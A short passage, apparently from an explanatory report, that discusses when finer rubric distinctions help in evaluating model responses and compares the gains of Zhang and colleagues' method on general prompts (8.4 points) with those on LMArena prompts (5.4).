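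Finer distinctions therefore help only when they are right more often than chance. The general prompts in the rubric experiment were well suited to such distinctions, because Zhang and colleagues had excluded creative tasks and kept prompts for which one response could be objectively better. The full method gained 8.4 percentage points over the initial rubrics on those prompts, compared with 5.4 on the LMArena prompts.
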